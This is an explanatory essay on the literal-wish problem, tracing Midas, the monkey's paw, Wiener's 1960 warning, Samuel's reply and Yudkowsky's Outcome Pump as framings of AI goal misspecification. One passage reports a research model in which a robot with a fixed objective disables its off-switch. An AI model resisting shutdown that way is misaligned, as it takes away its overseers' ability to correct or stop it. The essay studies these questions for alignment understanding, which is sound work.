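# The literal-wish problem from King Midas to Bostrom's perverse instantiation

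## Midas, the genie and the monkey's paw

Perverse instantiation is a way an artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm by succeeding at its task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a study of machines far more intelligent than any human. Such a machine would have a final goal, which is something it pursues for its own sake. Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, quotes Bostrom's definition of perverse instantiation as the machine "discovering some way of satisfying the criteria of its final goal" that goes against what its programmers intended when they defined the goal. The worry is much older than computers. For more than two thousand years people have told stories about literal wishes, which come true exactly as stated but against what the asker wanted, and writers on AI have borrowed those stories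 since at least 1960.

One of Bostrom's examples is the goal "Make us smile". Its programmers presumably picture a machine that tells good jokes, but a superintelligence might instead paralyse people's facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles. The philosopher John Danaher, summarising the passage for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains that the programmers would miss this because humans have innate and learned filters that keep such methods from occurring to them, and a machine may lack those filters. Bostrom allows that the machine may know quite well what the programmers meant. But its final goal is the one in the code, and what they meant matters to it only where knowing it helps to reach that goal.

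Wolf-Brenner objects that "intention" is too vague a word for the definition to depend on. People use AI largely because it finds solutions they have not thought of, and nobody can intend a particular solution before knowing what it is. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo surprised its own makers with move 37. They had not intended that move, yet it would be strange to call it perverse. Wolf-Brenner suggests looking into whether people confuse the unintended with the unanticipated, and that distinction seems to preserve most of what Bostrom wanted. AlphaGo's makers would have welcomed move 37 if someone had shown it to them beforehand, whereas anyone shown the paralysed faces beforehand would have said no. One can also ask whether the wishers in the old stories would have refused the results if they had seen them in advance.

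### What goes wrong in each tale

In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, Midas, king of Phrygia, returns the drunken Silenus to the god Bacchus, who is so pleased to have his foster-father back that he lets Midas choose his own reward. In Brookes More's 1922 translation, Midas replies, "Cause whatsoever I shall touch to change at once to yellow gold." Bacchus grants the wish but is sorry that Midas chose it. Midas leaves delighted and tries his new power on a twig, a stone and an apple, among other things. When his servants bring him a meal, the bread hardens under his hand, the meat turns to flakes of gold between his teeth, and the wine he has mixed with water becomes liquid gold in his mouth.

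Midas had not said that he would still need to eat and drink. But the wish was easy to undo. He admitted his fault and begged for pity, and Bacchus cancelled the gift and sent him to bathe at the source of the river that runs past Sardis, where the gold washed off him into the water. Aristotle, some three centuries before Ovid, had used the story more harshly. In the first book of the *Politics* he argues that coin cannot be the same as wealth, because a man may have plenty of it and still die of hunger, like Midas in the fable.

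The usual diagnosis is that the wish covers too much, but it is less clear that Midas worded it badly. In Ovid, he rejoices at first and imagines "everything of gold", so his words matched what he wanted at the time. He had not considered that his food would turn to gold too. Ovid blames him for the desire itself, writing that the gold tormented him no more than he deserved. A teaching text from Utah State University, *Midas and the Golden Touch*, likewise has him "driven by avarice". The wish still counts as a literal wish, because Midas would have refused the gift if he had foreseen what would happen to his food. It fits only half of Bostrom's definition, because nobody in the story discovers an unexpected way to fulfil it. The gold spreads by touch, as Midas described, and the god who granted the power was sorry for him.

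The sorcerer's apprentice has a different problem, which is that he cannot stop the spell he starts. Lucian told the story in his second-century dialogue *The Lover of Lies*, and Goethe turned it into a ballad in 1797. A magician's pupil has picked up the spell that sets a household object to work, a pestle in Lucian and a broom in Goethe. While his master is out, he orders it to fetch water, and for the first few trips it does what he wanted in the way he wanted. But he does not know the words that end the spell, and when he tells the object to stop, it carries on. He splits it with an axe, and then both halves carry water. The flood ends only when the master comes home.

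People who write about machines have read this tale in two ways. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, took it as a story about time, since the apprentice might have drowned if he had needed to look up the charm in his master's books. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the tale in his first BBC Reith Lecture, where his point, according to Tomorrow's Company's *Guilty* (2021), was that the apprentice set no limit on the water. Wiener's reading is closer to the older texts, in which the apprentice tells the broom to stop as soon as he has enough water, but it carries on. His original order would have been good enough if he had been able to cancel it. The tale therefore describes a failure of control rather than a perverse instantiation, because the broom never departs from the method the apprentice chose.

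W. W. Jacobs's short story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902) comes much closer to what Bostrom had in mind. As Wiener summarises it, the paw is a talisman from India that grants three wishes to each of three people. The first owner used his last wish to ask for death. The second, a sergeant major, finds his experiences too terrible to relate. The paw passes to his friend, who wishes for £200. Shortly afterwards, an official from the factory where the friend's son works comes to tell him that the son has died in the machinery. The company admits no responsibility but is giving the family £200 as consolation. The father wishes his son back, and a ghost knocks at the door. He uses his third wish to make it go away.

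The father gets exactly the £200 he wished for, but he didn't specify that the money must not come through his son's death, a condition so obvious that hardly anyone would think to state it. Unlike Midas, who turned out not to want what he asked for, the father did want the £200 and would have been happy to get it in almost any other way. The fault therefore lies wholly in how the wish was granted, which Bostrom's definition covers with the phrase "some way of satisfying the criteria". The story is also much bleaker about repair. Midas could appeal to the god who had granted his wish, but the father can only make more wishes on the paw that did the damage. His second wish goes wrong as the first did, and his third only undoes the second, leaving his son dead.

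The monkey's paw may not fit the problem exactly, because the holy man in Jacobs's story enchanted it to show that people who interfere with fate do so to their sorrow, which suggests that the harm was intended. A reader raised the general point in the discussion under Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Genies in fiction, the reader wrote, look for ways to trick the asker in order to prove something about rash wishes, while the other sort of agent does exactly what achieves the goal and goes against people's unstated goals as a side effect. Jacobs's paw may well be a trickster. But an agent that cared only about getting the £200 would have produced the same outcome if the factory happened to be the easiest source, and the father could not have told the difference.

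No such doubt arises about the genie in the *Arabian Nights*. A fisherman breaks the seal of Solomon that has kept the genie prisoner, and learns that the genie has vowed to kill him and will let him choose only how he dies. The fisherman has not asked for anything, so there is no gap between the words of a request and its meaning. He escapes by pretending not to believe that the genie ever fitted into such a small vessel. The genie climbs back in to prove it, and the fisherman shuts the lid. Wiener listed this story among tales in which "the agencies of magic are literal-minded", but it does not really belong there. The only argument for including it is that the genie keeps his own vow to the letter. The genie is an enemy, whereas the machine that freezes people's faces has no malice, so a programmer who looked only for signs of malice would not find any.

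### How Midas became a name for a problem about AI

Russell, who teaches at Berkeley, made the comparison with Midas familiar. Midas is not in Wiener's list of tales, nor does he appear in Bostrom's pages on perverse instantiation or the index of *Superintelligence*. In *The Myth Of AI*, published on the website Edge in November 2014, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) argued that the fear of AI taking over the world was a religious idea carried over into engineering. Lanier thought it distracted from the real danger, the devices that let any program, or any teenager, do physical harm. Russell was among those who replied.

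Russell's comment *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) describes the problem mathematically. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them (*k* < *n*), it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them. Russell likened this to the tales of King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the lamp, where "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

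A small example shows why the values become extreme. Suppose a steward has 100 coins to divide between gold and food, under instructions that count only the gold. Here *n* is two and *k* is one. The best plan under those instructions is to spend all 100 coins on gold. The instructions don't penalize buying food, but every coin spent on food is one not spent on gold. If the neglected variable doesn't compete with the counted one, maximizing the counted one doesn't require an extreme value for the other, which is presumably why Russell wrote "often" and not "always". The passage is part of a wider argument, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, about machines that make very good decisions. The quality of those decisions is measured by a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that may not match human values, which are hard to pin down.

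The formula fits Midas rather loosely, since his touch does not maximise anything, and it fits the apprentice no better. It best describes "The Monkey's Paw", a tale Russell left out, in which the sum of money is the only variable in the wish and the son's life is one of the many outside it.

The comparison still caught on quickly. In early December 2014 Grace wrote in her reading-group post that perverse instantiation was a very old idea, that genies were famous for it and that King Midas "had similar problems". She traced its application to AI back to at least 1947 and *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story by Jack Williamson. A commenter offered Russell's formula as a concise mathematical description of Bostrom's term. Bostrom then discussed Midas in a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, which was online by May 2015. He said the myth was more than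 a metaphor for greed and illustrated what happens when people give a powerful optimisation process "misconceived or poorly specified goals". His phrase covers both readings of Ovid, that Midas wanted something foolish and that he worded his wish carelessly.

By the end of 2016, the comparison with Midas had become a name for the problem. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), an article for the Future of Life Institute, quotes Russell, who describes a robot that brilliantly pursues the wrong objective, "to the destruction of mankind", and calls this "the old King Midas problem". Russell told Conn that what people ask for should be treated only as evidence of what they want, not as the objective itself. He and his colleagues expressed the idea as a game between a person and a robot. The robot's sole purpose is to make the person happy, but it starts out not knowing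 what would do so and has to learn from her behavior. Bacchus foresaw the harm in Midas's wish but did not question him about it. Such a robot would have asked, "Are you sure? Including your food, drink, and relatives?" and proposed a magic word to go with the touch.

The same uncertainty affects whether anyone can undo the wish. Conn reports that in the researchers' model, a robot with a fixed objective disables its off-switch because it couldn't finish if it were turned off. A robot that is unsure of its objective treats a person's decision to switch it off as a sign that its plan was bad, and allows it. Being able to stop the broom would have helped the apprentice more than being asked whether he really wanted water.

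In Ovid, Bacchus cancels Midas's wish when he asks, but the retellings used to warn about AI leave out this escape. Bostrom's Midas turns his daughter to gold. Ovid gives him no daughter; she is best known from Nathaniel Hawthorne's nineteenth-century version for children. In Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), the king turns his family, food and drink to gold and, according to a review published by AI and Faith, dies "in misery and starvation". This is Aristotle's ending, and it suits a warning about AI better than Ovid's, because the case for getting the objective right at the outset is much weaker if a god will cancel it on request. *Chaining the evil genie*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that disputes the argument, describes the "evil genie" or "king Midas" problem as a very common argument in introductions to AI risk. The post uses both names for the same problem, although Bacchus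 wished Midas well and the genie in the *Arabian Nights* meant to kill the fisherman.

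## Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning and Arthur Samuel's reply

Wiener retold the old tales near the end of an argument about machines that learn. He had taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology since 1919 and had coined the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. During the Second World War he worked on a mathematical theory of prediction to help anti-aircraft guns hit their targets. Afterwards he openly refused further military work, and Steve Heims, in an introduction to Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), recalls that most of his scientific colleagues thought him an eccentric at best. On 27 December 1959 he gave a lecture in Chicago at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The journal *Science* published his four-page adaptation of it on 6 May 1960.

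Wiener begins by entirely rejecting the view that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that its makers can therefore interfere with it or change its policy at any time. He argues that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which may make them both effective and dangerous. His main evidence is a program that played checkers (draughts).

### What the checkers program showed

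Arthur Samuel, the program's author, was an electrical engineer who had joined IBM in 1949. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* explains that his computer could not follow every line of play to the end of the game. The program therefore looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached. It rated the position on several features, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, multiplied each rating by a weight and added up the results. It then chose the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent would also play to win.

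The machine learned by changing the weights. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener gives example weights of 10, 3 and 2 for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, or alternatively 9, 4 and 4. Suppose move A leads to a position rated 3, 1 and 0 on those features, and move B to one rated 2 on each. With the first weights, A scores 33 and B scores 30, so the machine plays A. With the second, A scores 31 and B scores 34, so it plays B.

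In Wiener's account, the machine stops playing from time to time and calculates which weights fit the games that were won. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), describes a more continuous process. After each move, the program compared its earlier score for a position with a new score that drew on later play. If the two differed, it treated the earlier one as wrong and adjusted the weights. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 and gradually replaced those that seemed unimportant. Samuel gave all the features equal weight at the start, but at least 20 different ones had the largest weight at some point during the first 28 test games.

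Wiener reported that such a program could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play (Samuel's own figure was 8 or 10). His conclusion that these machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers is too strong. Samuel lost at checkers, but he could still stop the program and, if its learning went wrong, return it to an earlier state by hand. Wiener later acknowledged that Samuel was not an expert player and was able to win again after some instruction and practice. But the program does show that someone can write every instruction in a machine and still not foresee what it will do, and the rest of Wiener's argument depends only on that point.

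Wiener grants that people may in principle be able to understand any machine eventually, but they may not understand it in time. A driver whose senses and reactions are too slow may hit the wall before he can brake. An off-switch does not solve this, because the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about the position of his body.

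### The war game, the bottle factory and the slave

Wiener thought it quite possible that learning machines would help decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Samuel's program could learn from many games of checkers, but a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, as officers do, and somebody would have to write the rules that decide who wins. Wiener warned that if those rules do not match what the country wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything the country cares about, even its survival.

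This can happen even when the rules look sensible. Suppose they award a point for every enemy base destroyed but leave out the country's own cities, perhaps because everyone assumes that cities matter. A plan that sacrifices all the cities to destroy one more base then scores higher than a plan that saves them. This is the article's closest example of perverse instantiation, because the machine, unlike the apprentice's broom, finds its own way to meet the criterion, and the people who wrote the criterion would have refused the result if they had foreseen it.

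Wiener's more ordinary example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener tells this alongside the sorcerer's apprentice, as another case of stopping too late. But the machine's speed hardly matters here, because the owner could have looked in his warehouse at any time in those six months. His mistake was to ask for as many bottles as possible when he wanted bottles he could sell, and then not to check. A literal wish can therefore do harm even when the machine that carries it out is simple and neither learns nor has any intelligence.

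Wiener also compares the problem to slavery. Owners want a slave to be intelligent enough to help them and also to obey, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He imagines that clever Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must often have controlled their masters. He made the same comparison that year in the proceedings of a New York University philosophy conference. As *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) records, he wrote there only about "the contradictions besetting slavery as to its effectiveness" and set aside its cruelty, because he did not suppose that people would feel responsible for a machine's welfare.

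This part of the argument is weaker. A Greek slave had wishes of his own, which gave him a reason to manipulate his master, and Wiener does not show that a machine acquires wishes as it becomes more intelligent. His war machine needs no wishes to cause a disaster, because it does so by following its rules too closely rather than by disobeying them. The comparison works better as a point about supervision, since a master who cannot follow his slave's reasoning cannot easily tell whether the slave is obeying him.

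### The condition on Wiener's warning

After the tales of magic, Wiener concludes that when two very different agencies work together but communicate incompletely about their purpose, the results will be unsatisfactory. He says people should therefore make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want, rather than a colourful imitation of it.

Wiener's warning is conditional. It applies if we use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", because it acts so quickly and irrevocably that we lack the information to intervene in time. People usually quote only the second half of the sentence, which says we should be sure the machine's purpose is the one we really desire. On its own, that half seems to require a perfect statement of purpose for every machine. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a paper on AI in education, quotes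 the condition and calls the warning largely disregarded, but leaves out the word "efficiently". With that word, the warning also covers machines that people could stop in theory but not soon enough in practice, as in Wiener's reading of the sorcerer's apprentice.

People can avoid the danger Wiener described either by stating the purpose correctly or by keeping the ability to step in if they stated it badly. If Samuel had given his checkers program a bad purpose, he would have lost a few hours of computer time. The owner of the bottle factory could also have stepped in if he had been paying attention. But nobody can take back a nuclear launch, so a war machine that launches the missiles itself must have the right purpose from the start.

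Wiener does not explain how to get the purpose right or how to keep the ability to intervene. He closes by asking scientists to imagine where their new powers may lead, and warns them not to assume that rushing ahead is always better.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, whose program had been Wiener's main evidence, published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Samuel argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion. *How AI can be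 a force for good* (Taddeo and Floridi, 2018) traces the ethical debate about AI as a new form of agency to Wiener's article and Samuel's reply.

Wiener had stated almost the same premise at the start of his article, but rejected what people inferred from it. He could accept that a machine's behaviour comes from its program. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he agrees that there is "one sense" in which the designer built in all of the checkers machine's unexpected intelligence. But if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, Wiener adds, he should have had no difficulty in beating it. A programmer can be the source of a machine's behaviour and still be unable to predict it or stop it in time.

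The subsidiary intentions are a bigger problem for Samuel's argument, because they can follow correctly from an instruction and still be unwanted. A bottle factory told to maximise output might run all night and spend all the owner's savings on glass. Both would follow from his instruction, but he would want neither once he had more bottles than he could sell.

Samuel's 1959 paper contains an even clearer example. The program's score included a term that rewarded having more pieces than the opponent. Samuel fixed this term so that learning could not alter it, because it helped to define the task. He noted that if he reversed its sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would make it better at losing them. That behaviour would come entirely from the programmer, as Samuel said it must. But if he had reversed the sign by mistake,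 learning would have moved the program further and further from what he wanted.

Samuel's stronger point is that the machine has no will. That is a fair reply to Wiener's comparison with slavery, and to his remark that more capable machines bring closer the catastrophe that the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler foresaw, in which machines rule mankind. But it does not answer Wiener's examples of the war game and the bottle factory, where a human instruction causes the harm. Samuel seems to have thought that machines would be safe as long as all their intentions came from people, whereas Wiener worried about what people would ask for.

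Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised the level-headedness of a 1952 paper in which Wiener had been much calmer about computers, but wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought it ironic that Wiener had died in 1964, too early to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good.

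None of the disasters Wiener described had happened by 1981, but his warning was about machines that nobody could stop in time, and Samuel does not discuss any. He points out that people had used computers mainly to store and process information, work that usually leaves time to correct a mistake. Samuel also explains that Wiener was calm in 1952 partly because he believed computers would always be severely limited, which Samuel says was wrong. By 1981 engineers expected to fit a million circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square. If Wiener had been calm partly because he underestimated computers, their rapid improvement was a reason for him to worry more.

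### How Wiener's account changed

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener was more worried about what people would do with machines. He discusses an idea from Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had reviewed his earlier book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would predict the behavior of whole populations and help the state manage them. Wiener answers that such a machine is far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. The real danger, he says, is that some people might use it to increase their power over everyone else.

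The book's revised edition of 1954 already uses the monkey's paw and the genie to represent two kinds of machine. A decision-making machine that cannot learn is like the paw, because it will be "completely literal-minded". One that can learn is like the genie, because nothing obliges it to make the decisions its owners would have made or would find acceptable. An earlier passage about chess helps explain the difference. Wiener writes that if a designer does not build the rules of chess into a learning machine as fixed constraints, it may change without notice into a machine that does something else entirely.

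By 1964 Wiener no longer separated them in this way. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he expects learning machines to be literal-minded too. Magic grants what people ask for, he writes, "not what you should have asked for or what you intend", and a learning machine set to win a war game will pursue victory even if its own side is exterminated, unless survival is part of the definition of victory. This describes the war machine better than either of the earlier types, because the machine learns new ways to win but keeps the programmer's definition of winning.

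In 1960, Wiener's example was an enslaved Greek philosopher, who was dangerous because he did not really obey. The 1964 book adds the Slave of the Lamp, who never asks for time off or questions an order. Wiener worries there about the master, who may like such a servant because it lets him avoid responsibility for his decisions.

In the book, Wiener also discusses how people might stay in control. He explains that we usually get what we want through feedback, by checking our progress and turning back if something is wrong. The danger is greatest when nobody can inspect the machine until it has finished. He says he would hate to ride in a self-steering car on its first trial unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He also does not think fail-safe devices are enough. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself rather than explode when it breaks down, but only because he already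 knows that it might explode.

For machine translation, Wiener suggested having an expert translator correct the machine's work, as a schoolteacher corrects a pupil's, because nobody could write down complete rules for a good translation. On war, he said in a February 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that people were asking for machines to tell them when to push the button. He wanted machines that would show what would happen if people pushed it in many different circumstances, and would tell them when not to. But nobody could correct such a machine as the translator could, because expertise requires experience, and nobody had experience of a war in which both sides used atomic weapons.

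## Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump and the burning building

Wiener told people to make sure of a machine's purpose but did not explain how. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (24 November 2007) that careful wording would never be enough. The wish-granter in his essay is the Outcome Pump, an imaginary pocket device that has no mind and is not a computer program. Its user is trying to save their mother from a fire.

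The essay opens with a sample from the Open-Source Wish Project, whose contributors tried to word wishes so tightly that even a malicious genie could not twist them. Version 1.1 of their wish for immortality asks for a body that heals "three sigmas faster than the average" and never suffers an illness for more than ten days in a row or fifteen days in a year. Yudkowsky fears that the project is futile, because a wish's safety depends on the genie. He describes three kinds of genies: those to whom a person can safely say, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for," those for which no wish is safe, and those that are not very powerful or intelligent. He puts the Outcome Pump in the second group.

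### How the pump grants a wish

The pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the user connects it to a coin and specifies heads, the coin will land heads. In the story, any future that leads to a reset is inconsistent and never happens, so nobody lives through the failed attempts. The pump cannot break the laws of physics, and if the outcome is too unlikely, the pump breaks down first.

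The user can also choose a future function, which gives each possible outcome a probability of being reset. Yudkowsky describes this in words, but it amounts to a short formula:

new probability of an outcome ∝ prior probability × (1 − reset probability)

The prior probability is the chance of the outcome without the pump. The term in brackets is the chance that the pump does not reset after that outcome. An outcome becomes final only if it happens and no reset follows. After a reset, every outcome has its original probability again. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide each product by the sum of all the products, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

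In the essay's coin example, the reset probability is 99% for heads and 1% for tails. The chance of getting heads without a reset is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the chance of getting tails without a reset is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of tails, as Yudkowsky says. His other example is a mysterious machine that spits out money, with a suggested reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. This makes $100 ten times as likely as $10 to avoid a reset. But if the machine was a thousand times more likely to produce $10 before any resets, $10 is still the more likely result by a hundred to one.

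The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The user is in a wheelchair and cannot go in, and nobody is within earshot. The pump does not understand English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. The user holds up a photo of the mother's head and shoulders, has the pump pick out the rest of her body, and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. When the user presses Enter, the gas main explodes and throws her broken body high into the air, rapidly increasing her distance from the centre.

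As with the £200 in "The Monkey's Paw", the user gets what they specified in a way they would have refused. Unlike Jacobs's paw, which may have been a trickster, the pump has no intentions. Yudkowsky thinks the wish sounded safe because people never consider plans that they would rate as terrible. He supports this with the case of some early biologists who expected that selection for small groups would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters imposed such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females, because cannibals leave more descendants than animals that hold back. The biologists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves. This is the essay's only experimental evidence, but it is good evidence that people overlook ugly solutions. Danaher explains the programmers' mistake in Bostrom's smiling example in the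 same way.

### When the building explodes

Some commenters on the essay have objected that the explosion is unrealistic. They argue that firefighters rescue people from burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them out, so the pump would be more likely to produce a rescue. On this view, only a wish for something improbable is dangerous.

The essay gives no probabilities for the fire, so the numbers below are invented to test the objection. Suppose the mother, without the pump, has about a 0.9 chance of staying inside, 5 metres from the centre. She has a 0.1 chance of being 30 metres away with a rescuer, and a one-in-a-million chance of being thrown 100 metres by an explosion. With a mild future function, the pump accepts almost any outcome in which she gets out. With a steep one, the chance that it accepts an outcome rises tenfold for every 10 metres she is from the centre.

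| Outcome | Prior | Acceptance, mild | Result, mild | Acceptance, steep | Result, steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays inside (5 m) | about 0.9 | 0.001 | 1% | 3 in 10 billion | 0.03% |
| Rescued (30 m) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 99% | 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Thrown clear by an explosion (100 m) | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.001% | 1 | 99% |

The mother, the fire and the rough wish are the same in both cases. A rescue is initially 100,000 times as likely as the explosion, so the explosion becomes the more likely outcome only if the pump accepts explosions at more than 100,000 times the rate it accepts rescues. That ratio is 1.1 under the mild function and 10 million under the steep one.

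The objection therefore holds for mild settings when a good outcome is reasonably likely. One commenter suggested that a user might choose such a setting by allowing more time. If the pump nearly always resets unless the mother is more than 100 metres away within five seconds, something bizarre has to happen, whereas an ordinary rescue is enough if it allows 20 minutes.

But the objection is wrong about steep settings, which can produce the explosion even though rescue was never improbable. The essay does not specify how steeply the reset probability falls. If acceptance rose only in proportion to distance, as it does with the money, the explosion would have about one chance in 75,000. But the mother would have about a 60% chance of staying inside, and a user who saw that figure would be tempted to choose a steeper function. Yudkowsky also presents the future function as a way to get as much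 as possible of something when the user does not know the maximum, and that aim calls for a steep function.

Mild settings can also fail if every good outcome is rarer than the bad ones. In the essay, nobody can hear the user shout, so perhaps nobody is coming. Suppose the chance of a rescue is one in a million, and the chance of the mother falling to her death from a window is one in a hundred. If the pump accepts either outcome with probability 0.9 and accepts her staying inside with probability 0.001, she dies in the fall about 90% of the time. This happens because the user asked only for her to be outside, and falling is the most likely way for her to get there.

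The commenters also disagreed about where the prior probabilities come from. These probabilities cannot be the user's own guesses, because the pump works on the real world. If the next few minutes are already almost physically determined when the user presses Enter, the real chance of a rescue may be close to zero, even though rescues are common in general. The pump would then have to rely on some tiny physical accident, and nobody in the discussion could say with confidence which one.

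A mild pump might count as one of Yudkowsky's weaker genies, which would leave his classification intact. But his statement that no wish is safe with the Outcome Pump is still too broad, because the danger depends on how the user sets the device.

The pump has a safety device called the Emergency Regret Button. Every future function automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any outcome in which the user presses the button, so the pump is very unlikely to produce anything that upsets the user enough to press it. In the story, the user has barely begun to reach for the button when a burning beam falls from the sky and crushes them.

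The button helps more in the formula than the story implies. If the user failed to press it after an explosion only one time in a thousand, the explosion's chance under the steep function would fall from 99% to about 9%, and rescue would again be the most likely outcome. But in every explosion that remains, something has stopped the user from pressing the button. And if acceptance rose tenfold every 7 metres instead of every 10, the explosion's chance would return to about 99%. Wiener had pointed out that an off-switch is useless unless the operator knows when to use it, and here the operator must also be alive to press it.

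### Why patches fail

The obvious repair is to forbid explosions, so the user tells the pump to reset almost every outcome that scatters the building's materials over too large a volume. In Yudkowsky's story, the mother then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

A patch of this kind reduces the forbidden outcome's probability to nearly zero and divides the removed probability among the other outcomes in proportion to their existing probabilities. In the table, this would raise the probability of rescue to about 97%, even with the steep function. But a real fire has countless possible outcomes beyond the table's three. A nuclear explosion would move the mother further than a gas main explosion, and a more powerful genie could throw her out of the Solar System. Yudkowsky adds that a more intelligent genie might do something no human would think of, just as no chimpanzee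 would think of a nuclear weapon.

Yudkowsky imagines how the Open-Source Wish Project would have worded the request. This version defines "mother" and "building", then rules out explosions, crumbling walls that leave the building without boundaries, and waiting for a rescue worker to carry out the body after the fire. The list has no natural end. Yudkowsky compares it to programming a machine to add by entering one sum at a time, so that fifteen plus fifteen and fifteen plus sixteen each need a separate entry.

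People would reject a plan to blow up a burning building with their mother inside because they can imagine the explosion, foresee that she would die, and want her to live. They do not have a list of forbidden plans in their heads that includes this one. A patch that rules out a single plan contains the verdict but not the reasoning behind it, so it does not help with the next plan.

Stating the reason behind the wish, that she should live, would still leave out the user's desire for her to be unburned. Yudkowsky also considers her state of mind. It would be worse for a giant purple monster to seize her than for a firefighter to walk her out, though still much better than burning to death. A wormhole that left her on a desert island would save her life but separate her from everyone she knows. He asks whether the user would sacrifice the family dog to save her, then a convicted murderer, then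 every copy and memory of Bach's *Little Fugue in G Minor*. The user has probably never considered most of these questions, but the answers would affect which rescue they preferred.

Yudkowsky concludes that a full description of human values would be finite but long. He measures its length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result, in this case all the judgments a person would make. Because a brain is finite, some finite program could produce them. He argues that this program would not be short, because people value many things that do not reduce to happiness or reproductive fitness. This thesis became known as the complexity of value. From it he infers that a genie can be given "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

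### Whether the fire proves it

The burning building illustrates this conclusion but does not prove it. Distance from the centre was a very poor description of what the user wanted, so its failure does not show that every short description would fail. A user could ask for the mother to be outside within 20 minutes, alive and unhurt, with nobody else harmed. That wish would rule out the explosion, the fall and the falling beam. It would still allow the purple monster and the desert island, but most people would accept either if the alternative was losing her.

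The arithmetic comparison also raises a problem for the argument, because a short rule generates an endless table of sums. A long list of patches is therefore compatible with simple values that the user has not yet managed to put into words. The argument needs the premise that human values do not come from a short rule, which Yudkowsky states without arguing for it. The examples of the dog, the murderer and the fugue make this premise plausible, because they seem to involve different kinds of value, but they do not establish how long the shortest description of human values would be.

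Whether a shorter wish could be safe also depends on what "safe" means. A reader in the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay imagined asking for a long life from a genie that had to choose between two similar ones, one lasting 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and the other 201 years with a 21% chance. The genie might choose wrongly, but the reader would hardly mind. Granting the wish by turning the reader into a fungal colony would be a disaster, but anyone who knew the reader at all could have predicted the objection. If a wish needs only to prevent disasters, it may not have to include every value a person has. Yudkowsky's best answer is that nobody can predict which omitted value will matter, especially when the wish affects more than one building for longer than an afternoon. This is a strong reason for caution with a powerful genie, but it does not prove that no shorter wish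 could be safe.

Another reader would have used the pump anyway if nothing else could get the mother out, because a small chance of a good result was better than none. That seems reasonable if she would otherwise die. A third reader replied that the lesson was meant for artificial intelligence, where the possible losses were almost unlimited.

Yudkowsky allows one very short wish, asking the genie to do what one should wish for. It can be that short only because the genie already has the user's values, in which case, he says, the user need not say anything. Readers tried to get the same result from an unsafe genie. One proposed "I wish for you to interpret my wishes how I interpret them." Others pointed out that people have no settled interpretation of many cases until someone asks, and that a genie could supply the missing answers only if it had an extremely accurate model of the person.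 No machine had such a model in 2007.

### The dispute over language models

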